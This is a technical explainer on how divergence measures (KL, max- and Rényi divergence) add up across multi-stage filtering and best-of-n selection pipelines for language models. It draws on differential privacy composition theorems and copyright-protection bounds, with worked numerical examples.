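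For best-of-n stages, the mixed rule gives a bound less than one nat below the sum of the max-divergences, because it uses the smaller KL divergence only for the last stage. With two stages on the same score, this bound exceeds the true KL divergence by only (1 − 1/n)/m.

The rule also limits how wrong the naive sum can be. The true total exceeds it by at most the sum of the gaps between max-divergence and KL divergence at every stage before the last. For a best-of-n stage with continuous scores, this gap is 1 − 1/n. If a pipeline has only best-of-n stages, adding the usual values of log n − (n−1)/n, plus one nat for every stage except the last, therefore gives a valid upper bound. This bound also holds for language models, where Beirami and colleagues showed that the usual values are upper bounds. In the rare-set pipeline, the first stage's gap is 94.5 nats, which accounts for all of the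 naive sum's error.

### Why hard filters are exempt

A hard filter has no gap at all, since every survivor has the same log-ratio, log(1/p), where p is the pass rate. However a later stage shifts the weights among the survivors, the average of a constant stays the same. So if the first stage is a hard filter and the second is anything at all,

KL(P2‖P0) = KL(P2‖P1) + log(1/p).

The naive sum of the KL divergences for the half-pass filter followed by best-of-10 was 2.096 nats. With continuous scores, this sum equals the total KL divergence exactly. The naive sum is also exact for any number of hard filters followed by one stage of another kind.

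The exemption depends on the hard filter's position, because a hard filter at the end of a pipeline does not hold the log-ratios of earlier stages constant, as the rare set shows. The naive sum can also be too large. In the earlier example, where a filter removes everything above the base median, putting best-of-10 first does not change the final distribution, so the true total is still 2.096 nats. The naive sum, however, rises to 1.403 + 6.931 = 8.334 nats.

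### The weak triangle inequality

The mixed rule gives no useful bound if an earlier stage has infinite max-divergence. This happens in the training rounds with normally distributed scores, because the factor e^score has no upper limit when the scores have none. Rényi divergences of finite order can still be finite there, but they don't add either. For best-of-2 applied twice to the same score, the order-2 divergences of the stages sum to 0.575 nats, but the true order-2 divergence of the two stages together is 0.827 nats.

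Mironov proves an inequality that does hold, the general form of the weaker triangle inequalities mentioned earlier. Choose an order α above 1 and two numbers p and q, both above 1, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then

D_α(P2‖P0) ≤ (α − 1/p)/(α − 1) · D_pα(P2‖P1) + D_q(α−1/p)(P1‖P0),

where the expressions after each D are orders. The proof starts from the sum that defines the left-hand side, Σ P2^α · P0^(1−α), and writes each term as a product of one factor that involves only P2 and P1 and another that involves only P1 and P0. Hölder's inequality then bounds the sum of the products by a product of two separate sums, one for each stage, with the factors raised to the powers p and q. Those powers are why the orders go up.

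With α = 2 and p = q = 2, the inequality reads

D_2(P2‖P0) ≤ 1.5 · D_4(P2‖P1) + D_3(P1‖P0).

For best-of-2 twice, this gives 0.928 nats against the true 0.827. Bounding the pipeline at order 2 therefore requires the stages' divergences at orders 4 and 3, where they are larger, and the last stage's divergence is also multiplied by 1.5. Changing p to 1.25 changes the orders to 2.5 and 6, lowers the multiplier to 1.2, and brings the bound to exactly the true value, 0.827. Mironov also describes a choice of p that puts both stages at the same order, which is convenient if a stage comes with only a single figure. For α = 2, that order is 2 + √2 (about 3.41) and the multiplier is √2.

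The required orders rise with the number of stages, because each further application raises them again. If p = q = 2 at every step, a bound at order 2 on a ten-stage pipeline requires the first stage's divergence at order 513. For a best-of-2 stage, that divergence is 0.682 nats, close to its max-divergence of 0.693. Other choices of p can keep the orders lower for early stages, but only by raising them for later ones.

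For KL divergence the order on the left must fall to 1, and with p fixed the multiplier then grows without limit. Altschuler and Chewi (2024), in *Shifted Composition III*, avoid this by letting p approach 1 at the same time. Their result is

KL(P2‖P0) ≤ 2 · KL(P2‖P1) + D_2(P1‖P0).

For two training rounds with normal scores, this gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 2 nats, which is the exact total, while the mixed rule gives infinity. For best-of-2 applied twice, it gives 0.674, better than the mixed rule's 0.886. For best-of-10 applied twice, it gives 4.466, worse than the mixed rule's 3.705, because doubling the last stage's KL divergence adds a lot when that stage is strong.

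Letting p approach 1 faster or slower produces a whole family of bounds. For any c above zero,

KL(P2‖P0) ≤ (1 + c) · KL(P2‖P1) + D_(1+1/c)(P1‖P0).

Altschuler and Chewi's version has c = 1, and the mixed rule is the limit as c goes to zero. At c = 0.1, the bound uses the first stage's Rényi divergence at order 11. For best-of-10 applied twice, this bound is 3.615 nats, equal to the true value. A designer who knows the first stage's divergence at several orders can compute the bound for each and keep the smallest.

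### Stages that change very little

The naive sum is nearly right if the last stage is gentle enough relative to the earlier stages. Chewi and Wibisono bound the correction using the last stage's *chi-square divergence*, the average over P1 of the squared difference between P2/P1 and 1. The correction is at most the square root of that divergence multiplied by the sum of 2 and the order-2 divergence of everything before the last stage.

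Because of the square root, the bound allows a large correction even when the final filter is weak. A final filter that rejects 1% of candidates has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, but the square root of its chi-square divergence is 0.1. If the earlier stages have an order-2 divergence of 3 nats, the bound allows a correction as large as 0.5 nats, fifty times the final filter's own KL divergence.

A square root also appears if we bound not the total KL divergence but the *total variation*, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, and Pinsker's inequality bounds it by √(KL/2) at each stage. *MMLA* (2026) combines the two inequalities, summing √(KL/2) over repeated updates to bound a system's drift. Ten stages of 0.0002 nats each give 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so no event becomes more than 10 percentage points more or less likely.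 This guarantee needs only the per-stage KL divergences, but it limits differences in probability, not ratios, so it would allow a one-in-a-million event to become a one-in-ten event.

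## Does KL divergence add when each stage filters a new part of the output?

When each stage generates and selects a new part of the output, the stages' KL divergences add up exactly to the total. The sum needs neither the correction term nor the max-divergences that repeated filtering required. If a stage's divergence depends on the earlier parts, we have to average it over the earlier parts that the filtered pipeline produces, not those that the base distribution would have produced.

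### The chain rule

Suppose an output has a first part x1 and a second part x2. The *chain rule* for KL divergence is

KL(P‖P0) = KL( P(x1) ‖ P0(x1) ) + Σ P(x1) · KL( P(x2 given x1) ‖ P0(x2 given x1) ).

The proof starts from the log-ratio of the complete output, which is the log-ratio of x1 plus the log-ratio of x2 given x1. KL divergence is the average of this sum over P, which equals the sum of the two averages. The first log-ratio depends only on x1, so its average is the KL divergence of the first part. Averaging the second log-ratio over every x2 that can follow a particular x1 gives the second stage's KL divergence after that x1, and this is then averaged over x1. All the weights come from P, so each x1 counts in proportion to how often the filtered pipeline produces it. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) gives the same proof for continuous quantities, where the main extra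 work is to check that the second average is well defined.

Suppose the cook picks the best of ten dishes for each of three courses. If scores are continuous, each stage has a KL divergence of 1.403 nats whatever the earlier courses were, so the whole dinner has a KL divergence of 4.208 nats. Choosing the best of 1,000 complete dinners has the same max-divergence but a KL divergence of 5.909 nats. The course-by-course figure is lower because each of the three stages falls 0.9 nats short of log 10, a total of 2.7 nats, while the single best-of-1,000 stage falls just under one nat short of log 1,000.

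For an output with T parts, the rule applies to the first part and the remainder, then to the next part and what is left, and so on. The parts before stage t are its *history*. The total KL divergence is the sum of the T stages' KL divergences, each computed given the stage's history and averaged over histories from P.

Language models write text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the rule applies with each token as a part. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use it to measure how far apart two models are. Summing over all possible texts is infeasible, so the usual method samples texts from the first model and averages their log-ratios. The result is right on average but noisy, and it can even be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. Their method also samples texts from the first model, but it computes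 the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position and adds these divergences. By the chain rule, the two methods have the same average, and Amini and colleagues prove that the variance of theirs is never larger. They compared a GPT-2 model before and after training it to write positive film reviews, and their method gave the most stable estimates of those they tried.

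The chain rule holds for any two distributions over sequences, even if the pipeline selected complete texts. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) applies the rule to best-of-64 selection on complete answers, which has a KL divergence of at most 3.175 nats. The token-level divergences must add up to the same total, so on average at most about three tokens per answer can have a conditional KL divergence above one nat, however long the answer is.

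### Why later selection leaves earlier costs alone

In part-by-part filtering, the second stage filters x2 after x1 is fixed, so it doesn't change the distribution of x1. The first stage's log-ratio depends only on x1, so its average stays the same too. The correction term from the previous section, which arose because repeated filtering changed the weights in that average, is therefore zero.

The stages' KL divergences no longer add if a later stage can reject an earlier part. Suppose the first part is A or B with equal base probability, and a best-of-2 stage raises the probability of A to 3/4, which gives a KL divergence of 0.131 nats. A checker then accepts 90% of second parts after A but only 10% after B.

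If the pipeline keeps the first part and redraws only the second until the checker accepts it, the second stage's KL divergence is 0.105 nats after A and 2.303 after B, for an average of 0.655. By the chain rule, the total is 0.131 + 0.655, or about 0.79 nats. If the pipeline instead redraws both parts after each rejection, the checker becomes a hard filter on complete outputs that passes 70% of them, with a KL divergence of 0.357 nats. But A makes up 96% of the final outputs, because most outputs with B fail. The stage divergences sum to about 0.49 nats, but the true total is 0.72.

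Many pipelines mix the two layouts. For example, a pipeline may generate several answers, filtering each one block by block, and then choose the best. The final choice is repeated filtering, so the safe bound is its KL divergence plus the max-divergence of all the earlier stages. With ten best-of-4 blocks followed by a best-of-4 choice among finished answers, the bound is 0.636 + 10 × 1.386, or 14.5 nats, about twice the naive KL sum of 7.0.

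The chain-rule sum still bounds the final output's KL divergence if the pipeline discards earlier parts at the end, provided it discards them regardless of their content. For example, a model might write out its reasoning, with selection at every step, and then show the user only the answer. By the data processing inequality, the answer's KL divergence is at most that of the reasoning and answer together.

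### Blockwise best-of-n

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) introduced blockwise best-of-n, which builds a text one block at a time. At each step, it draws n candidate blocks, each a fixed number of tokens long, and keeps the one that scores highest. The scorer has to rate unfinished text, ideally by predicting how good the finished text will be, but the divergence bound is the same however accurate those predictions are.

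Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the whole text is at most

(expected number of blocks) × ( log n − (n−1)/n ).

Their proof is recursive. Choosing the first block is an ordinary best-of-n stage, so its KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n. If the text ends within that block, nothing more is added. Otherwise, the remainder is itself a blockwise best-of-n text that starts from a longer context, and the same argument applies to its first block. By the chain rule, the total KL divergence is therefore at most the bound per block multiplied by the average number of blocks in the texts that the pipeline writes. For n = 4, the bound per block is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 nats, so if these texts take ten blocks on average, the total is at most 6.36 nats.

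*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this bound because there is no straightforward way to measure the KL divergence of blockwise methods. Its method aims to improve whichever of several objectives a response serves worst. With blocks of 16 tokens, the reported bounds grow quickly with the number of candidates. Dividing them by the bound per block gives the average number of blocks.

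| Candidates per block | Reported KL bound | Bound per block | Implied average number of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 0.193 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 9.43 | 0.636 | 14.8 |
| 8 | 18.11 | 1.204 | 15.0 |
| 16 | 27.73 | 1.835 | 15.1 |

Response length hardly changes here, so nearly all of the increase comes from stronger selection within each block. The score on the worst-served objective rises from 0.68 to 1.27 over the same range.

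Blockwise selection can reach a given score with far fewer draws than best-of-n, but its divergence accumulates with every block. Vijayavallabh ran it with 64 candidates per ten-token block on answers of up to 200 tokens. Over twenty blocks, the KL bound is 63.5 nats and the max-divergence bound is 83.2 nats. Choosing once among 64 complete answers gives bounds of 3.2 and 4.2. A language model judge only slightly preferred the blockwise answers. When Vijayavallabh held the blockwise pipeline to the same total max-divergence as the single choice, log 64, it did worse.

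The per-block bound is loose when blocks are short, for the same reason that the best-of-n formula was loose for a coin. Suppose each block is a single token, and the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the only other token 0.01. Even if the scorer always ranks the unlikely token higher, best-of-4 raises its probability only to 0.039, and the KL divergence is 0.025 nats, well below the bound of 0.636. Ordinary text contains many tokens this predictable.

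The bound must use the expected number of blocks in filtered texts, because selection can change that number a great deal. For example, suppose a base model's text ends after each block with probability 0.2, so its texts average five blocks, and the scorer ranks any continuation that doesn't end above any that does. With n = 4, the text ends only when all four candidates end it, which has probability 0.0016, so the average rises to 625 blocks. The base model's average would give a bound of 3.2 nats, but the correct bound is 398 nats. The true KL divergence is 133 nats even if the scores depend only on whether the text ends.

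### Selection rules that depend on earlier outcomes

Blockwise selection is already adaptive, since each block's score depends on the text before it. The chain rule still applies because it doesn't assume that the parts are independent. If the KL divergence at stage t is at most c_t after every possible history, then its average over histories is also at most c_t, however likely each history is. So the total KL divergence is at most the sum of the c_t.

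A best-of-n stage with fixed n satisfies such a cap, because its KL divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n for every base distribution and every score. If the starter turns out unusually brown, the cook can switch from judging dishes by flavour to judging by colour, and the bound for the dinner is still 4.208 nats.

The rule may also use information that is not part of the output, such as the scores of dishes that the cook rejected earlier. When that information is fixed, the stage is an ordinary best-of-n stage, so its KL divergence is at most the cap. Given only the output so far, the stage's distribution is a mixture of these best-of-n distributions. KL divergence is convex, so the mixture's KL divergence is also at most the cap.

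Vijayavallabh proves the corresponding result for max-divergence, with even weaker assumptions about the selection rule. Suppose a user asks m questions, choosing each one after seeing all the earlier answers, and the pipeline answers each by selecting one of n fresh draws from a base model. Even if the user is trying to steer the pipeline and the selection rule is arbitrary, the record of all m answers has a max-divergence of at most m · log n. For ten questions and n = 64, the bound is 41.6 nats, the same as if the user had fixed the questions in advance.

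A cap on KL divergence that holds after every history can be far above the average divergence. *Anchored decoding* shifts the next-token probabilities of a safe model, trained without certain protected works, towards those of a stronger model. It limits the KL divergence from the safe model to a rate of k nats per token. At k = 3, it guarantees at most 600 nats for a 200-token answer, but in Vijayavallabh's tests the token-level divergences added up to only 165 nats per answer on average. By the chain rule, this average estimates the KL divergence over whole answers. At k = 10, the guaranteed limit rises to 2,000 nats but the measured average rises only to 171, because the method then almost always uses the stronger model's probabilities unchanged.

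### Costs that vary with the history

Sometimes no useful cap on the divergence exists, or the pipeline reaches it so rarely that the cap overstates the typical divergence. We then need the average divergence, which is easy to measure on the wrong histories by mistake.

Suppose a model answers mathematics questions, and 1% of its opening paragraphs begin a formal proof. Call this set of openings R. The first stage raises the probability of R to 0.5. After an opening in R, the second stage redraws the rest of the answer until a proof checker accepts it, and the checker accepts one continuation in 1,000. After any other opening, the second stage keeps the first continuation. The second stage's KL divergence from the original model is therefore log 1000, or 6.908 nats, after an opening in R and zero after any other.

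A team that tests the second stage alone would probably feed it openings from the base model. Only 1% of those lie in R, so the stage's expected KL divergence seems to be 0.01 × 6.908 = 0.07 nats. In the running pipeline, half of all openings lie in R, so it is 0.5 × 6.908 = 3.45 nats.

*Complete Diagrammatic Axiomatisations of Relative Entropy* (2026) gives the chain rule in a form that suits this case. If a process takes one of two branches, with probability p in the first distribution and q in the second, the total KL divergence is that of the choice between branches, plus p times the KL divergence within one branch, plus 1 − p times that within the other. The base probability q affects only the first of these terms. Here p is 0.5 and q is 0.01, so the choice of branch costs

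0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) = 1.61 nats,

and the total is 1.61 + 3.45 = 5.07 nats, after rounding.

| Method | First stage | Second stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, averaged over base openings (wrong) | 1.61 | 0.07 | 1.68 |
| KL, averaged over filtered openings (exact) | 1.61 | 3.45 | 5.07 |
| KL, with the second stage's cost after its worst opening | 1.61 | 6.91 | 8.52 |
| Max-divergence | 3.91 | 6.91 | 10.82 |

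The last row describes the worst path through the pipeline, which half of all outputs follow. The first stage makes an accepted proof 50 times as likely, and the second multiplies that by 1,000, for a total factor of 50,000.

The mistake also shows up in the number of draws the second stage needs per answer, which averages 11 on base openings but about 500 in the running pipeline. A team that sees such a jump after connecting two stages should suspect that the first stage is producing histories for which the second needs many more draws.

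Averaging over base histories can also overstate the second stage's expected KL divergence if the first stage avoids openings where that divergence is high. If the first stage had lowered the probability of R to 0.1%, the second stage's expected divergence would be 0.007 nats instead of 0.07.

If a team can test only on base histories, it can still get a bound from the first stage's max-divergence, c1. No history is more than e^c1 times as common after filtering as before, and KL divergences are never negative, so the true average is at most e^c1 times the base average. In the proof example this gives 50 × 0.069 = 3.45 nats, which is the exact value because R is the set that the first stage amplifies most. After a best-of-n stage the factor is at most n. The factors multiply across stages, so after a few strong stages the bound is too large to be useful. The team would then do better to record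 histories from the running pipeline and average over those, as Amini and colleagues do with sampled texts.

### Rényi divergence uses the worst history

Rényi divergences of order above 1 have no such averaging rule. The *Rényi composition rule* replaces the average with a supremum, which is the largest value over all histories:

D_α(P‖P0) ≤ D_α( P(x1) ‖ P0(x1) ) + sup D_α( P(x2 given x1) ‖ P0(x2 given x1) ).

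This is the general form of the upper bound for part-by-part filtering that Bun and Steinke proved. Altschuler and Chewi (2023), in *Shifted Composition I*, prove it as follows. Write d(x1) for the second stage's divergence of order α after x1. Splitting the sum in the definition of Rényi divergence by first part gives

e^((α−1) · D_α(P‖P0)) = Σ P(x1) · ( P(x1)/P0(x1) )^(α−1) · e^((α−1) · d(x1)).

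We replace d(x1) with its largest value and take that factor out of the sum. The remaining sum is the same expression for the first part alone, and taking logarithms gives the rule.

An average over P is not enough because the middle factor in that sum gives extra weight to histories that the first stage made more likely. At order 2 in the proof example, openings in R make up half of the filtered outputs but receive 99% of the weight. Adding the first stage's order-2 divergence of 3.23 nats to the second stage's average of 3.45 would give 6.68 nats, but the true order-2 divergence is 10.13. The composition rule gives 10.14.

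Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, note that Rényi divergence lacks KL's chain rule, and they construct an example for orders between 0 and 1. The base process tosses n fair coins. The altered process does the same, except that with probability s it gives heads on every toss. Its KL divergence from the base grows roughly in proportion to n, while its Rényi divergence stays bounded for any number of tosses. With 100 tosses and s = 0.1, the KL divergence is 6.61 nats and the Rényi divergence of order 1/2 is 0.105 nats. Computing the order-1/2 divergence of each toss given the earlier ones, averaging it over histories from the altered process and adding up the results gives more than 6 nats, about sixty times the order-1/2 divergence between the full sequences.

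Rényi divergences do add if the parts are independent under both distributions, a fact Esposito and colleagues use in their proofs. They also add if each stage's divergence is the same for every history. This holds for the cook's dinner, whose order-2 divergence is exactly 3 × 1.661, or 4.98 nats.

Rényi entropies, which measure how unpredictable a single distribution is, have a similar problem. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) gives an example in which the order-3 entropy of a pair is 0.607 nats, but the entropy of one member plus the conditional entropy of the other is 0.981 nats. Some inequalities relating these quantities hold for every pair, but each use changes the order, which makes them unsuitable for many purposes. The weak triangle inequality for repeated filtering has the same drawback.

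The supremum in the composition rule covers only histories that the filtered pipeline can produce, as Altschuler and Chewi point out. A hard filter that removes every opening in R would therefore reduce the second stage's term to zero at every order. But if the first stage only made R extremely rare, say with a probability of one in a billion, the composition rule would still add the full 6.908 nats, while the KL chain rule would add less than a hundred-millionth of a nat.

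Vijayavallabh's paper shows how misleading a rare history can be. In its example, a block has two binary tokens. The base model almost always produces 00, and the first token is 1 with probability one in a million. After a first token of 1, the second is 1 with probability 0.001. A best-of-2 stage prefers 11 to 00, and 00 to 10. No block becomes more than twice as likely, so the stage's max-divergence is at most log 2. But the stage almost always discards 10, so after a first token of 1, the second is now 1 with probability 0.9995, about 1,000 times the base value.

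The two facts are consistent because the log-ratios have opposite signs. A first token of 1 has become about 500 times less likely, which gives a log-ratio of −6.21 nats. The second token's log-ratio is then +6.91, and the two add up to log 2. A supremum over histories would include the 6.91 nats but not the −6.21, because it takes the worst case at each token separately. The KL chain rule multiplies the second token's divergence by the probability that the first token is 1, about two in a billion.

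An earlier draft of the paper wrongly claimed that blockwise selection limits the probability of any later stretch of text given all the text before it, and a reviewer supplied the counterexample. Under the corrected theorem, the next r blocks have a max-divergence of at most r · log n given the text up to a block boundary. If the given text ends inside a block, no bound that depends only on n and the lengths involved can hold.

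The same example shows why every block needs fresh draws. Some pipelines score a candidate block by letting the model also write the next block. If the pipeline then keeps that continuation, it has chosen both blocks at once, and the second block's log-ratio given the first can be 6.91 nats even though n is only 2. A pipeline can avoid this by using the look-ahead text only for scoring, then drawing new candidates for the next block.

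## Can the total be certified below the sum of the worst cases?

In part-by-part filtering, the total can often be certified below the sum of the worst cases if the certificate is allowed to fail for a small share of outputs. The sum of the max-divergences covers an output that reaches the largest ratio at every stage, but even if such an output exists, it may almost never occur. For the cook's three-course dinner, the sum of 6.908 nats corresponds to a dinner in which every dish ranks at the very top, while the average log-ratio is only 4.208 nats.

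The total log-ratio of the output is random because the output is random. It is the sum of one random term per stage, and with many stages such a sum rarely comes close to its maximum unless the terms are positively correlated.

### A bound with a small allowance

Choose a threshold t, and let δ be the probability that the pipeline's output has a total log-ratio above t. Then for every set A of outputs,

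P(A) ≤ e^t · P0(A) + δ.

The proof splits A into the outputs whose log-ratio is above t and the rest. The outputs above t have total probability δ under P, so those in A have probability at most δ. Each remaining output in A is at most e^t times as likely under P as under P0, so together they have probability at most e^t · P0(A) under P. Adding the two bounds gives the inequality. With δ = 0 it is the ordinary max-divergence bound. Because δ is added, the inequality cannot show that an event has probability below δ under P.

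The proof gives a slightly larger δ than necessary because it counts the full probability of outputs above t, although the term e^t · P0(A) already covers some of it. Steinke shows that the smallest δ that works for a given t is the *hockey-stick divergence*, which is the probability of exceeding t under P minus e^t times the probability of exceeding it under P0. For a single best-of-10 stage with t = log 5, the winner exceeds the threshold with probability 0.537 and a base candidate with probability 0.074. The smallest δ is therefore 0.537 − 5 × 0.074, or about 0.17.

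Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use both versions of δ to work out how many draws best-of-n needs to match a better model. They call the simple tail probability *coverage*. They don't assume a cap on every ratio because, unless answers are merely right or wrong, such a cap is unlikely to hold for the long texts that current models write.

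A KL bound alone barely constrains this tail, as the rare set showed, but it becomes useful if the log-ratio usually stays near its average. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" one trained without a particular copyrighted work. If the KL divergence is at most k, and the log-ratio is within 20% of its average except with probability δ, the paper's lemma gives the inequality above with t = 1.2 · k. A pipeline's gain therefore depends on the spread of its log-ratios, which differs greatly between kinds of stage.

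### Hard filters gain nothing

Every survivor of a hard filter has the same log-ratio, so the total over several hard filters is a constant, and every output's total exceeds any threshold below that constant. Ten filters that each pass half of their candidates have a total of 6.931 nats. Lowering t to 6 nats gives a tail probability of 1, and even the smallest valid δ is 1 − e^(−0.931), or 0.61.

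### Twenty best-of-10 stages

A best-of-n stage with continuous scores has the log-ratio log n + (n−1) · log u, where u is the winner's rank. The winner has rank at most u with probability u^n. The quantity E = −n · log u therefore exceeds any value s with probability e^(−s), which makes it an exponential random variable with mean 1. Substituting it gives

log-ratio = log n − ((n−1)/n) · E.

The standard deviation is (n−1)/n, so for best-of-10 the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.9 nats around its mean of 1.403.

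In part-by-part filtering, the winner's rank among possible next parts has this distribution after every history, even if the scoring rule changes with the history, so the exponential variables of different stages are independent. Over 20 stages of best-of-10, the total log-ratio is 20 · log 10 minus 0.9 times the sum of 20 independent exponentials. That sum has a mean of 20 and falls below 11.08 only 1% of the time. The total log-ratio is therefore 46.1 nats in the worst case and 28.1 on average, and for 99% of outputs it stays below 46.05 − 0.9 × 11.08, or about 36.1 nats.

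| Best-of-10 stages | Sum of max-divergences | Mean log-ratio | Bound with δ = 1% | Bound with δ = 10^(−6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 46.1 | 28.1 | 36.1 | 41.2 |
| 100 | 230.3 | 140.3 | 159.9 | 176.8 |

For 20 stages, lowering the threshold t from 46.1 to 36.1 nats reduces the factor e^t from 10^20 to about 5 × 10^15. At t = 36.1, the smallest valid δ is 0.0048, about half the tail probability.

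For a single stage, the bound is barely below the worst case, because the density of the winner's rank is highest at the top. As stages are added, the bound per stage falls towards the mean but not below it, so for best-of-10 the total bound can never be more than 39% below the sum of the worst cases. The reduction can be larger when selection is weaker. For a hundred stages of best-of-2, the worst cases sum to 69.3 nats, while the mean total is 19.3 and the 1% bound is 30.2.

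These figures also hold for language models, even though their outputs are point masses and the log-ratio no longer has exactly this distribution. A uniformly drawn rank can determine each block of a text, as in the simulated coin and the proof by Beirami and colleagues, so any set A of texts corresponds to a set of rank sequences. The inequality holds for every such set, so it holds for A with the same t and δ. For Vijayavallabh's twenty blocks with 64 candidates each, the bound with δ = 1% is 72.3 nats, about halfway between the KL bound of 63.5 and the max-divergence bound of 83.2.

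If the exact distribution of the log-ratio is unavailable, Rényi divergences give a slightly looser bound. At order 2, the exponential of the divergence is the average of P/P0 over the pipeline's outputs. A positive quantity is at least 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so the log-ratio exceeds the order-2 divergence plus log(1/δ) with probability at most δ. At order α, the added term is log(1/δ)/(α−1). Mroueh's caps for best-of-n give 1.661 nats per stage at order 2, so the total divergence over 20 stages is at most 33.2 nats. Adding log 100 gives a 1% bound of 37.8 nats, compared with the exact 36.1. The best order, about 2.3, lowers the bound only to 37.7.

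### What differential privacy bounds

Most theorems about sums of random log-ratios come from differential privacy. Steinke's example of the problem is an employer who sees how many employees are being treated for cancer, and who notices that the count rose on the day a particular person joined. Each count seems harmless, but the difference between two of them reveals a diagnosis. A *mechanism* is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and releases an output, for instance such a count with random noise added. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. The mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set S of outputs,

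P(M(x) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(x′) in S) + δ.

This is the inequality for filtering, with the output distribution on one dataset in place of P and the output distribution on the other in place of P0. Proofs about several releases fix one pair of datasets and compare two distributions over the sequence of outputs. They don't depend on where those distributions came from, so they also apply to a base distribution and a filtered one. Each release is a new output, so a series of releases has the part-by-part layout even though every mechanism reads the same data.

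Differential privacy bounds the probability ratio from both sides because either dataset can play the part of x. With δ = 0, every log-ratio lies between −ε and ε. A filter can reduce an outcome's probability to zero, so its log-ratio may have no lower bound. The copyright criterion of Vyas and colleagues is also one-sided, since it limits only how much likelier an output may become than under the safe model. *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023) notes that this suits copyright law, whose requirement is also asymmetric. The max-divergence sum needs only the upper bound, but the next theorem needs both.

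### Advanced composition

Suppose a stage never rejects anything outright but accepts each candidate with a probability between 0.905 and 1, depending on its score. Dividing by the average acceptance probability changes no outcome's probability by more than a factor of e^0.1 in either direction, so every log-ratio lies between −0.1 and 0.1. For k stages of this kind, with limits ε_1 to ε_k, the *advanced composition theorem* allows

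t = ½ · Σ ε_j² + √( 2 · log(1/δ) · Σ ε_j² ).

If each of 100 stages has a max-divergence of 0.1 nats, the squares add up to 1. For δ = 10^(−6), the bound on the total is 0.5 + 5.26, or about 5.8 nats, compared with 10 nats from adding up the max-divergences.

Steinke's proof starts from the fact that P0/P averages exactly 1 over P, because the probabilities under P0 sum to 1. The log-ratio therefore cannot be +ε for every output. At most a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) of outputs, or 52.5% when ε is 0.1, can have that value, and the rest must lower the average log-ratio. The KL divergence is therefore at most ½ε², which here is 0.005 nats, a twentieth of the stage's largest log-ratio.

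The second step controls the spread. Take a number λ above zero and average e^(λ · log-ratio) over the stage's outputs. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, shows that this average is at most e^(½λ(λ+1)ε²). Across stages these averages multiply, so the exponents add. If the total log-ratio exceeds t, then e^(λ · total) exceeds e^(λt), which can happen with probability at most

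e^(½λ(λ+1)S − λt), where S = Σ ε_j².

Choosing λ = t/S − ½ minimizes this, and setting the result to δ gives the theorem. A normal approximation suggests a similar threshold with less work, but Steinke points out that its error shrinks only like 1/√k, so for 100 stages the error is still far above one in a million.

The stages don't have to be independent, as long as each limit ε_j holds after every history. The bound on the average of e^(λ · log-ratio) then holds after every history too, so selection rules can depend on earlier outcomes. This version of the theorem still assumes that the limits are fixed in advance.

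The plain sum is the smaller bound when there are few stages. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10^(−6), advanced composition first helps at 31 stages. It gives 1.7 nats at ten stages, where the sum is 1, and 21.6 at 1,000 stages, where the sum is 100. Beyond that, the square-root term makes up less and less of the bound, because the mean grows in proportion to the number of stages. At 10,000 stages the bound is 102.6 nats, 50 of which come from the mean.

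Once ε exceeds 2, ½ε² is larger than ε itself, so strong stages need a sharper first term. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, state the theorem with ε_j · (e^(ε_j) − 1)/(e^(ε_j) + 1) in place of ½ε_j². At ε = 0.1 the two hardly differ. At ε = log 10 the sharper term is 1.88 nats, below the worst case of 2.30, while ½ε² is 2.65. An optimal bound also exists, but Bun and Steinke report that computing it for stages with differing limits is #P-hard, so no fast algorithm for it is known.

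Privacy work can rely on weak stages because its target totals are small. Steinke gives an ε of about 1 and a δ of at most one in a million as typical. A filter selective enough to be useful often exceeds such a total in a single stage.

### A mild filter that breaks the theorem

A hard filter that rejects 9.5% of candidates has a max-divergence of 0.1, which is also the upper limit for the stage that accepts every candidate with probability at least 0.905. Someone who checks only the max-divergence might apply advanced composition to 100 such filters, each on a new part of the output, and certify a total of 5.8 nats with δ = 10^(−6).

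The true log-ratio is 10 nats for every output. Let A be the set of outputs that pass all 100 filters. Its base probability is e^(−10), about 0.0045%, so the certificate would cap its final probability at 1.4%, but its actual final probability is 100%. The proof fails at its first step because the average of P0/P over P is 1 only if the filter leaves every outcome possible. Here the average is 0.905.

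For best-of-n stages, too, the log-ratio falls without bound as the winner's rank approaches zero. The exponential distribution derived above is enough to certify a total below the sum of their worst cases, without a privacy theorem.

### Selecting again among the same candidates

Under repeated filtering, stage log-ratios are no longer independent, because later stages change which earlier log-ratios survive. Twenty best-of-10 stages on the same continuous score are equivalent to one best-of-10^20. Its log-ratio is 46.05 nats minus an exponential variable with mean 1, so the mean is 45.05 nats and the bound with δ = 1% is 46.04 nats. More than 99.99% of outputs exceed the 36.1-nat threshold here, compared with 1% in the part-by-part case.

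Even when every stage is weak, it isn't safe to certify a total below the sum of the worst cases. Suppose a property has a base probability of one in a billion, and each of 100 stages always accepts candidates with the property and accepts others with probability 0.905. Every stage stays within the limits of ±0.1. If all 100 act on the same candidates, they multiply the property's odds by about e^10, which raises its probability to 22 in a million. Advanced composition with δ = 10^(−6) would allow only about 1.3 in a million.

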